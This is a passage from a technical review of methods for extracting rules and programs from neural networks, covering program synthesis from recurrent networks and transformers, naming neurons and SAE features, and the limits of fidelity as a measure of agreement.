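MIPS found a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs and three attempts, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The tasks were limited to those that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures involved networks that always gave the right answer.

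Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. Sometimes the hidden states were noisy, so a few entries in the list of inputs and results were wrong and no short formula fitted them all, though a person could often still recognize the formula. In other cases, such as the tasks of finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as continuous quantities, so dividing its states into bits or integers did not work.

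### From recurrent networks to transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. They design the form of these programs by choosing a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. They also provide a library of simple operations, such as selecting earlier tokens that match the current one.

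Huang and colleagues' method can translate a transformer into an exactly equivalent program under a simplifying assumption about the network, but this program is usually enormous. A search then removes the parts that have little effect on the output and replaces others with operations from the library. The researchers count the result as a success if the program gives the same answer as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

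For a transformer that finds the most common character in a string, the program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those three lines calculate each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share. MIPS failed on similar tasks. The two methods deal with different kinds of networks, but the difference in their results also shows the advantage of allowing real numbers in the rules, because a network can use these shares without turning them into bits or integers.

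The search succeeds mainly when the network has learned a method that works on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

| Type of task | Programs found when the model handled longer inputs | Programs found when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting or copying | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as correctly nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

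Huang and colleagues think the models that could not handle longer inputs probably had no short program to find. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their method can miss a program that exists, and it may have done so in the five failures on formal languages.

*Weights to Code* (2026) uses a transformer whose design forces it to compute in discrete steps, so there is no need to approximate its hidden states with integers after training. But like DEXiRE, the method explains a network built to be easy to explain.

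### Omissions and coincidences

The main risk of designing the symbols and rules is leaving something out. GAVEL's rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation". This matches a scammer who threatens people with arrest over unpaid tax, but not one who promises a refund. Better detectors would not help, because the refund scam contains no threat to detect. Someone has to notice the gap and write another rule. Writing it is quick if the elements it needs already exist.

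Searching for symbols can reveal concepts that nobody thought to list. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, contrasts them with networks whose concepts people specify before training. But Rozenfeld and colleagues point out that an SAE may not learn the particular concepts that a safety policy needs. A search over SAE features could find many unexpected concepts but no symbol for "threaten".

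The risks of searching are easiest to see in a method that resembles GAVEL but searches for its rules. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, build small logical rules from SAE features of the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they create three binary symbols: whether it is active at the last token, at any token, and at two or more tokens. Across 42 layers, this gives about two million symbols. The program ranks them by:

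|share of the class with the symbol on − share of the other inputs with it on|

This equals how far Geng and colleagues' purity score is from 1. Because it ignores the sign, it also finds symbols that are on less often for the class, which purity misses. The program then searches for a rule that combines a few of the top symbols using at most five logic gates, such as AND or OR.

With two million candidates, some will look useful by chance. Most of the tasks have 924 examples for choosing symbols, split about evenly between two classes. If the symbols were independent coin flips, we would expect the best one to score about 0.17, enough to classify about 58% of those examples correctly. The true figure would be different because real features are not coin flips and many are rarely active. Spanioli and David report accuracy on separate test examples, which exposes this kind of coincidence but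 not a misleading pattern that appears in both the training and test examples.

Some of the resulting rules make sense. One that separates human resources tickets from IT tickets joins two features with OR, and an automatic description links one of them to employment discrimination. But a rule for deciding whether a sentence answers a question uses five features with these descriptions:

- calculations and functions in science and technology;
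- intellectual property;
- social awareness or activism;
- crises and emergencies;
- punctuation and formatting.

None of these has an obvious connection to the task. The descriptions may be wrong, or the rule may rely on quirks of the dataset, and a reader can't tell which from the logic alone.

Too few symbols can also make a correct rule impossible. When the task was detecting sadness in tweets, 95% of examples had the same values for the top eight symbols as some example with the opposite label. No rule over those eight symbols can classify both examples in such a pair correctly. With 128 symbols, the figure fell to 0.2%, but more of the test tweets had combinations of values that never occurred in training.

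Even a completely correct rule found by search can be unreadable. Michaud and colleagues show a program that outputs the sum of the last five numbers in a list. Before they simplified the network's weights, the program had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as "a becomes −b + c + 190". The 483 is only an offset. The first input, x, changes one variable from 483 to 483 − x, and the program subtracts the result from 483 to recover x. After simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both versions are correct, but most readers could work out what the network does only from the simplified one.

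Automatically generated rules can be narrower than rules people design. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compares rules that experts wrote to catch malicious messages with rules that an AI system wrote from a single example. The AI's rules caught fewer malicious messages but raised far fewer false alarms. This is only an analogy, because the rules apply to messages and not to activations. Starting from one example also makes a narrow rule more likely.

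### Comparisons on the same model

None of these studies compares hand-written rules with searched ones using the same model, symbols and inputs, though some make narrower comparisons.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with a classifier that learned to recognize the nine kinds of misuse directly from Mistral-7B's activations. The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 92%, compared with 96% for GAVEL. The classifier's false-alarm rate averaged 7% and was 35% for phishing. It did better than GAVEL on SQL injection, a way of attacking databases, with 97% against 94%. Rozenfeld and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on examples of misuse often learn irrelevant patterns. But the classifier produces no rules, so the results do not show whether rules found by search would have the same problem. A better test would give a rule learner the presence vectors for the same 23 elements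 and compare its rules with the hand-written ones on new conversations.

Spanioli and David come closer to separating the effects of the three choices, although a program produced all of their rules. The table shows how average accuracy on 24 tasks changed with each choice.

| What changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbols: last token of one layer, or all tokens in all layers | 72.8% or 79.3% |
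| Way of finding the rule: the best or worst of three methods | 80.5% or 78.4% |
| Form: logic gates, or four other kinds of classifier on the same symbols | 80.5%, or 80.4% to 80.6% |

The choice of symbols made the largest difference. The form made almost none, perhaps partly because the program scores each symbol separately. Like information gain, this scoring can miss useful combinations of symbols, and a more flexible form helps little without them.

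Symbols that record only whether a feature is present also work better on some tasks than others. Using all layers and tokens, the five-gate rules beat a classifier that uses all 16,384 SAE features of one layer by 2.6 percentage points on tasks that depend on content, such as spotting spam. On tasks that depend on how sentences or ideas relate, such as recognizing paraphrases, the rules were 5.6 points behind. When both were limited to the last token of that layer, the rules were 7.6 points behind across all tasks.

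For GPT-2 small, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) provide the closest comparison to Friedman and colleagues' rules in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They showed another language model examples of each head's attention weights, and it wrote Python programs to predict the weights from the text alone. They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlapped with the real ones. The programs fitted later layers better than earlier ones, the opposite of the pattern for Friedman and colleagues' rules.

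The two groups measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. A head that always gives its full weight to the previous token has a very simple attention pattern, but the information it copies from that token may be complicated. So a short program can describe the head's attention pattern even if hundreds of skip-gram rules cannot describe its output.

Hayes and colleagues also found that for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. Using the best program instead of the intended one raised the average overlap from 0.46 to 0.61. This suggests that many heads have similar patterns, but also that a program can fit a head well even when it was written from another head's examples.

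How well a program fits a head may also matter little to the model's behavior. Hayes and colleagues replaced GPT-2's heads with programs, starting with the best fits. Until they had replaced about half of the heads, the model's scores on question-answering tests were nearly the same as when they deleted those heads instead. For many of these heads, the scores therefore couldn't show whether a well-fitting program was better than no head at all.

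## How do we know what a binary symbol stands for?

A reader learns very little from a rule such as "IF unit 12 is on AND unit 40 is on THEN bedroom" until the units have names. Naming unit 12 "bed" and unit 40 "lamp" makes the rule seem to explain how the network recognizes a bedroom, but any other names would give the same fidelity, because a program that applies the rule uses only the activations.

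If unit 12 really responds to curtains, the rule can still match the network on every image, but a reader who trusts the name will make mistakes, such as expecting the rule to hold for a bedroom with a bed and no curtains. Even if each name agrees with its unit on 80% of images, a reader who judges both conditions by name will get both right on only 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Names therefore need to be tested separately from the rule. Researchers use the term "grounding" for connecting symbols to the input or to human concepts.

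### Finding the formula that best overlaps a unit

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, name units by searching for logical formulas. For image networks, they use a dataset in which people have labeled the pixels with concepts such as "water" and "blue". The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the images and enlarge each unit's grid of activations to the size of the image.
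2. Count the unit as "on" at the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activations across the whole dataset.
3. Score every concept by how well its pixels overlap with those where the unit is on, and keep the ten best.
4. Extend these with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keep the ten best formulas, and repeat up to a maximum length.

The score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels where the unit is on and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds)

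The overlap score is 1 if the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 if they share none. For one unit, the search found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". An example with eight made-up pixels shows how such a formula can build up. The unit is on at pixels 1 to 4, and pixels 5, 6 and 8 are blue.

| Formula | True at pixels | Shared with the unit | In either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 3, 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
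| water | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

Scores in practice are much lower. Mu and Andreas labeled each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognizes places. The average IoU was 0.059 when each label was a single concept and 0.099 when it combined up to ten. The extra concepts can correct a misleading label. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the ten-concept formula also included tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, and reached 0.17.

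*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measured how much units' activations overlap with formulas of three concepts. On average, the formula was true at only 15% of the pixels where the unit was on, and the unit was on at only 18% of the pixels where the formula was true. The high activation threshold partly explains this low overlap. If a unit is on at 0.5% of pixels and a formula is true at 2%, their intersection over union (IoU) can't exceed 0.25, even if the formula is true at every pixel where the unit is on.

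A higher IoU doesn't always mean a better name, either. La Rosa and colleagues point out that longer formulas can raise the score artificially, because they give the search more ways to fit the same pixels. The search is also limited to labeled concepts. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They think the unit detects vertical rails, a concept missing from the dataset. When they inspected 128 units by hand, they judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

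### Lower activations and a guaranteed search

These names describe a unit only at its highest activations. In the rules, a unit usually counts as "on" much more often, so a name based on its top 0.5% of activations may not fit the symbol in the rule.

La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations above zero into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each. In the lowest range, 93% of the units they examined had uninformative formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks get the same kind of formula. Yet the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and only 0.09 in the highest, probably because colors and low activations both cover large parts of an image. Comparing IoU across thresholds would therefore favor the least useful formulas.

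About 85% of the units responded to unrelated concepts in at least part of their activation range. For example, one unit's formulas involved windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. Whether concepts are unrelated is a subjective judgment, but these results suggest that a symbol with a low threshold often has no single meaning.

The search can also miss the best formula because it permanently drops any formula outside the top few. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) avoids this by calculating upper and lower limits on the IoU that each partial formula could reach with more concepts. If one formula's upper limit is below another's lower limit, the algorithm can safely discard the first formula. The formula left at the end is the best one of the allowed length.

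They found that the older search had missed the best formula, or connected its concepts differently, for 9% of units in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. But the gains were small. In the first network, the average IoU for the affected units rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

Sometimes the two searches found formulas with the same IoU but different implications. The older search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't support that claim. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exception only to flowers, where the data can test it.

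The guarantee covers only the chosen concepts, images and formula length. If nobody has labeled vertical rails, the best formula still can't mention them.

### Grounding by changing the input

Overlap is only a correlation, so a unit that seems to detect boats may detect the water around them. Changing the input gives stronger evidence because it tests whether a particular part of the input affects the symbol.

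For text, Geng and colleagues ground a symbol in a word if the symbol is true and hiding the word makes it false. In their DistilBERT experiment, however, they checked whether a whole AND became false. An AND becomes false when any one of its conditions does, so the words they found describe the AND as a whole and not any particular symbol in it.

Even for a single symbol, the threshold can distort which words appear to matter when we hide them one at a time. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and "sad" and "depressed" each add 0.7 to the activation. If a text contains both words, hiding either one leaves the activation at 0.7. The symbol stays true, so neither word appears to matter. In another text, "sad" might add 0.48 and "the" only 0.04. Hiding either word brings the activation below 0.5, so both appear equally important. Hiding words in groups would help in the first case, and recording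 the change in activation would help in the second.

The test also starts only from symbols that are true, so it can't find words that keep a symbol false, as "twitter" does for the web-address feature that Friedman and colleagues studied. It measures only whether the symbol changes, and hiding "sad" may turn the symbol off without changing the network's output.

Mu and Andreas also used names to predict mistakes. They studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One unit's formula included the word "nobody" in the second sentence, and this unit pushed the model toward "contradiction". When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly switched to "contradiction". In the image network, a unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture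 of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room".

These examples connect the name to the output as well as the input. But Mu and Andreas chose them by hand, and other units may also have responded to the change. They warn that their formulas are not causal proof that a model represents a concept.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

For language models, the usual approach is to show another model the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and ask for a description. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of that project's highest-scoring descriptions.

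They treated each description as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero for every text that fits the description and for no others. This claim can fail in two ways:

- **False alarms:** a text fits the description, but the neuron is off. Precision, the share of fitting texts that turned the neuron on, was 0.64.
- **Misses:** the neuron is on, but the text doesn't fit. Recall, the share of activating texts that fit the description, was 0.50.

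For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" was on for a sentence with "Wednesday" and for one about Philadelphia, but off for one with "Thursday".

The original scores did not reveal these errors because they used only ten texts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts will expose the mistake is only about 0.5%. A test with equal numbers of texts about each year would give the description a precision of 0.50.

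The researchers also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggest. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron does represent the year, the model should answer 2001.

They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, changing groups of neurons at once. Changing neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where the effect was somewhat larger. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the concepts were present in the layers tested, but the descriptions were poor guides to where they were. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, so part of the problem may be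 that a single neuron is too small a unit to name.

The descriptions can also be vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A binary symbol must be either true or false for a text about pasta, but this description doesn't settle which.

### Do names work better for SAE features?

The names of SAE features have similar problems. Many come from Neuronpedia, a public directory where language models write short labels for features based on the texts that activate them most. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested some labels by generating new texts to match them. It reports that texts generated from the label "third-person singular verbs" did not activate the feature, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

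A label can also be accurate for some kinds of text and fail on others. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B features that had labels describing content and were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Karne then checked how often these features were inactive for other versions of the sentence with the same meaning.

| Version of the sentence | Off, layer 16 | Off, layer 53 |
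|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The comparison with English is somewhat unfair, because Karne chose features that were active for the original English sentences. The comparison between the two alphabets avoids this problem, because the Serbian sentences differ only in script. Karne looked only at the last token, so some of these features may have been active earlier in the sentence. Still, a rule that raised an alarm when a "violent content" feature was active at that token could work well in English and miss many cases in Serbian, and its user couldn't tell this from the label.

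Different features can also have the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined expert-written labels for 722 features in two language models. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". A rule could therefore read "IF plural nouns AND NOT plural nouns" without being a contradiction, because the two conditions refer to different features.

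These figures probably overstate the problem for most rules. Many of the features concern singular and plural words, and some features that share a label belong to different models and so would never appear in the same rule. McCann proposes testing a label on texts that activate only one of two similar features. If the label fits both features equally well, a judge using it to identify the texts that activate the intended feature will be right only about half the time.

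A label that predicts when a feature is active may not describe what the feature does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes between describing what activates a feature and describing how the feature affects the model's output. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed features that were strongly associated with a concept and found that the association only imperfectly predicted whether removal would have the matching effect. Either some features don't have the function their names suggest, or the removal test misses real effects.

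### Names based on weights

Some methods avoid example texts altogether. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use the fact that each SAE feature has two lists of numbers: an encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the model's activations. They compare these with the model's own lists for each token:

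- input score = encoder direction · the token's input embedding
- output score = decoder direction · the token's output weights

Tokens with high input scores should activate the feature, and the feature should make tokens with high output scores more likely to come next. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest output scores included "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified when judged by output scores, though this share depends on the thresholds they chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers mostly had clear input tokens, while those in late layers had clear output tokens, so checking only input or only output tokens would leave many features unlabeled.

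To check the output names, they set semantic features to 0 and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. The change was larger than for a comparable non-semantic feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and type of name. This is partly expected, because they chose features that directly raise a token's score, and removing such a feature should usually lower that score. But the result confirms that the names describe real effects. Non-semantic features may still matter, for example by directing attention in the next layer.

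In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone. On a broad sample of features with high-quality Neuronpedia labels, their best version agreed with the label 56% of the time. They trained it on Neuronpedia labels for other features, so it may have learned some of the same mistakes. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a description is correct. As *DECODE* (2026) points out, SAE features have no known correct descriptions to check against, and different scoring methods can disagree about the same description.

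## How is agreement between rules and network measured, and what does a high score hide?

A rule with well-named symbols can still be wrong about the network. Researchers usually check for this with a single number, fidelity. For n test inputs, it is

fidelity = (number of inputs where R(x) = N(x)) / n

Here R(x) is the rules' output for input x, and N(x) is the network's.

One number can hide a lot. The two-unit network outputs "yes" when 2·h1 + h2 exceeds 2. If h1 and h2 are spread evenly and independently over their ranges, the AND rule and the OR rule both have a fidelity of 75%, but they make opposite mistakes:

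| Measure | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 75% | 75% |
| Fidelity where the network outputs "yes" | 50% | 100% |
| Fidelity where the network outputs "no" | 100% | 50% |
| Coverage | 25% | 75% |
| Fidelity on covered inputs | 100% | 67% |

The second and third rows give per-class fidelity, which measures agreement only on the inputs that the network puts in one class. If "yes" means that a patient needs treatment, the AND rule misses half of the patients the network classifies as needing it, while the OR rule misses none.

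Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy at least one rule's condition. The rest get a default answer. The AND rule covers a quarter of the inputs and agrees with the network on all of them. The other 50 points of its fidelity come from the default "no". ECLAIRE also gives a default class to inputs that its rules don't cover, so its published fidelity combines agreement from the rules with agreement from the default.

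Fidelity also needs a baseline. If b is the share of inputs on which the network gives its most common output, then always giving that output has a fidelity of b. A simple way to correct for this is

adjusted fidelity = (fidelity − b) / (1 − b)

This score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for always giving the network's most common output, and negative for anything worse. Both rules in the table score 0.5. But if a network outputs "no" on 95% of inputs, rules with a fidelity of 96% score only 0.2.

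### A benchmark where a constant answer does best

MB-HIST is one of the tasks that researchers have used to compare ECLAIRE, CGXPLAIN and NEUROLOGIC. The goal is to tell two types of breast cancer apart using the activity of 1,004 genes in about 1,700 patients. Only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type, lobular carcinoma, so always answering "ductal" is 91.3% accurate. These are the results that Geng and colleagues report:

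| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 87.9% | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| CGXPLAIN | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| NEUROLOGIC | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| Always "ductal" | 91.3% | Not reported |

All four rule sets are less accurate than the constant answer. The figures for CGXPLAIN match those Hemker and colleagues report for a version that ignores the hidden layers. Their full version was 90.2% accurate, still below the constant answer's 91.3%.

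The researchers do not appear to have rebalanced the test sets. Rebalancing would make this comparison unfair, because a constant answer is only 50% accurate when the two classes are equally common. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used stratified splits, which keep the original class proportions. Both Hemker and colleagues and Geng and colleagues used random splits and do not mention rebalancing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did give the classes different weights when they trained their networks, but this does not change which patients are in the test set.

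The gap between NEUROLOGIC and the constant answer is smaller than the variation between splits, so it doesn't show that NEUROLOGIC is worse. But these accuracies also don't show that any of the methods had learned to recognize lobular carcinoma. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' network was itself only 91.2% accurate.

They therefore consider AUC more meaningful for this task. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen lobular case a higher score than a randomly chosen ductal one, counting ties as half. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 50%. The network had an AUC of 88.4% and ECLAIRE's rules had 77.4%, so both had learned something about telling the two types apart.

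For rules like ECLAIRE's, which output a class rather than a probability, AUC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. If Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calculated it this way, we estimate that the rules recognized about 63% of the lobular cases and mislabeled about 9% of the ductal ones. Because ductal cases are ten times as common, the rules mislabeled more ductal cases than they found lobular ones, which is why they are less accurate than labeling every case ductal.

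Fidelity is harder to judge because the baseline depends on the network's outputs, and the papers do not report how often each network answered "lobular". A network with an accuracy of 91.2% could give that answer for almost no patients or for as many as 17.5% of them. Rules that never answered "lobular" would therefore have a fidelity between 82.5% and nearly 100%. If the network's AUC also came from its yes-or-no outputs, this baseline was about 85%, and ECLAIRE's adjusted fidelity was only about 0.3. A published table of the network's outputs against the rules' outputs would remove the need for such guesses.

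### Copying the network or being right

Rules that closely match an inaccurate network will also be inaccurate. On FICO, where the task is to predict whether homeowners will repay their credit, CGXPLAIN's rules had a fidelity of 92.4% but an accuracy of only 71.4%. The network itself was only slightly more than 70% accurate.

When the network gets a test input wrong, rules that copy its answer lose accuracy, and rules that give the correct answer lose fidelity. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. With more than two classes, the rules can also give a third answer, which lowers both measures.

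This puts a limit on the two scores together. On inputs the network gets right, the rules can score on both measures, but on its errors they can score on at most one. So

fidelity + accuracy ≤ 1 + the network's accuracy

If a network is 80% accurate, rules that copy it perfectly are also 80% accurate, and rules that are always correct have a fidelity of 80%, meaning they agree with the network on 80% of cases. No set of rules could reach 95% on both accuracy and fidelity.

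Zhou argues that the dilemma comes from confusing two goals. One is to use the network to find an accurate model that people can understand. The other is to understand the network itself. At the time, most researchers judged rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training runs, and ease of understanding. Zhou proposes dropping fidelity for the first goal and accuracy for the second. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable for the second goal, because they do not show how the network works.

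This is a sensible way to resolve the dilemma. A hospital looking for a simple diagnostic rule should therefore ignore the fidelity column of the MB-HIST table, and an engineer investigating the network should ignore the accuracy column. The method that scores best in both columns may still not be the best for either of them, because the hospital also needs to know how many lobular cases the rules miss, and the engineer needs to know whether the rules copy the network's mistakes.

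Overall fidelity can be high even when the rules miss most of the network's errors, so fidelity should also be measured separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong. If a network is 91% accurate, rules that match all of its correct answers and none of its errors still have an overall fidelity of 91%. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules matched 99% of the network's answers on training examples but only 10% of its errors.

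Fidelity and accuracy are also easy to mix up. In Hemker and colleagues' results for FICO, ECLAIRE has a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9%, which would make its rules about 14 points more accurate than the network. The two numbers are probably swapped, because rules fitted directly to the correct answers were only 70.6% accurate.

### Would perfect rules make the network unnecessary?

Rudin doubts that explaining a network with a second model is a good idea. If the explanation always agreed with the network, she argues, we could use the explanation instead. If it agrees only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and if people cannot tell which ones are wrong, they should not trust the explanation or the network.

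The first half of this argument assumes that perfect rules would be short enough to understand. Rudin writes that the original model would be interpretable if the rules matched it perfectly, but two models can give identical outputs even if only one of them, or neither, is readable. For example, the DNF version of a 10-of-20 rule is exact, but it replaces a single unit with 184,756 ANDs, which is too many to understand.

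If short, perfect rules exist, replacing the network with them achieves the first of Zhou's two goals, so it isn't an objection to extracting rules. Training the network may have been the easiest way to find them. But people outside the company that runs a network usually can't replace it, so they may still need rules to find out what it does.

The second half of the argument is weaker when the rules and the network run side by side, because anyone can then see when the two disagree and withhold the explanation in those cases. This does not help someone who has only the rules, or who wants to know in advance how the network will behave.

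A high agreement score can also hide rules that agree with the network for the wrong reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is a rule that wrongly cites race. A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict new arrests. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race directly. Even a close fit between the linear model and the scores would not show whether COMPAS uses race.

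Her alternative is to train an interpretable model from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS. She finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features like these. She acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages for images, where interpretability is also harder to define. Her argument therefore applies more directly to networks that read medical records than to language models.

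Hemker and colleagues try to measure whether rules rely on the same inputs as the network. They rank the input features by their importance in the rules, and again by their importance to the network according to two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. They then compare the rankings with a score called rank-biased overlap:

overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

A_d is the share of features that the top d places of the two rankings have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the lower places count. CGXPLAIN's rules scored 10% to 20% higher than ECLAIRE's, but the score depends on p. If two long rankings differ only in the order of the top two features, the score is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and about 0.9 when p is 0.9. SHAP and LIME are also approximations, so a high score may only mean that two explanations of the network agree.

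On artificial tasks such as XOR, researchers know which features matter. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE's rules for XOR rarely include inputs other than the two relevant ones, while many of DeepRED's rules rely heavily on irrelevant inputs, even though its rule set has 88% fidelity.

### Agreement on familiar inputs

Rules that use the wrong features can stop matching the network when the inputs change. The rule "IF h1 is above 0.5 THEN yes" matches the two-unit network perfectly only while h2 is twice h1. If h1 and h2 vary independently, its fidelity drops to 75%.

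Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether this happens in small transformers. Although they did not extract IF-THEN rules, one of their simplifications replaced each activation pattern with the center of its cluster, which is also a common step in extracting rules from recurrent networks.

One study trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the type of a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket. The models learned to compute the nesting depth in the first layer and use it in the second to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

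An attention head decides where to look by comparing a list of numbers for the current token, the query, with a list for each earlier token, the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** they kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- **Clusters:** they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centers.
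- **One-hot attention:** they gave all the attention to the token with the highest score, instead of spreading it over several tokens.

They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training sequences. Then they compared the simplified and original models on familiar arrangements of brackets, new arrangements, and sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

A simplified model that kept only four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Simplifying the model by clustering led to a similar gap. A researcher who studied either simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new inputs.

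The version with one-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements of brackets but was slightly more accurate at greater depths, where the original got about 75% of brackets right. Agreement on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore does not guarantee agreement on another.

Friedman and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the models' errors. The simplified keys and queries seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lose finer ones the original needed for harder cases. With eight dimensions, the simplified model made errors similar to the original's at shallow depths, but at depths of 11 and 12 it did poorly on cases the original often got right.

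They found a similar pattern in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions, which they then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying the attention heads one at a time changed more predictions in the new languages than in Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. When they reduced one head from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model agreed with the original on these words 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in a new language. This head seems to copy text by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pattern.

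These agreement scores for code include only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they don't measure whether the simplified models copy its mistakes. The models were also small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying several parts together could cause larger differences.

Using more varied data to choose the clusters or directions might reduce the gap but may not remove it, because a feature that matters for unusual inputs can account for very little of the variation in the activations. Friedman and colleagues compare this with early research on the eye, which used simple images of bars and grids. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so no experiment with those images could have revealed what those cells do.

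Average fidelity over a random test set mostly measures how well the rules match the network on inputs like those used to find them. Researchers should therefore measure fidelity separately on inputs that differ from these, such as text in another language, longer texts or patients from another hospital.

### Changing an activation to test a rule

Researchers can also test a rule by changing the activations it mentions. Suppose a rule depends on the symbol "unit 7 is above 0.4". We can run the network on an input where the symbol is true, lower unit 7 below 0.4, keep the rest of the layer unchanged, and then run the later layers. If the rule describes how the network works, the output should change exactly when the rule predicts.

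The result can depend on which value we choose for "off". In the two-unit network, suppose an input has h1 at 0.8 and h2 at 1.6. Lowering h1 to 0.3 gives a sum of 2.2, so the network still outputs "yes". Lowering it to 0.1 gives 1.8, and the output becomes "no". Both values are below the threshold of 0.5, so any rule that uses this symbol treats them the same.

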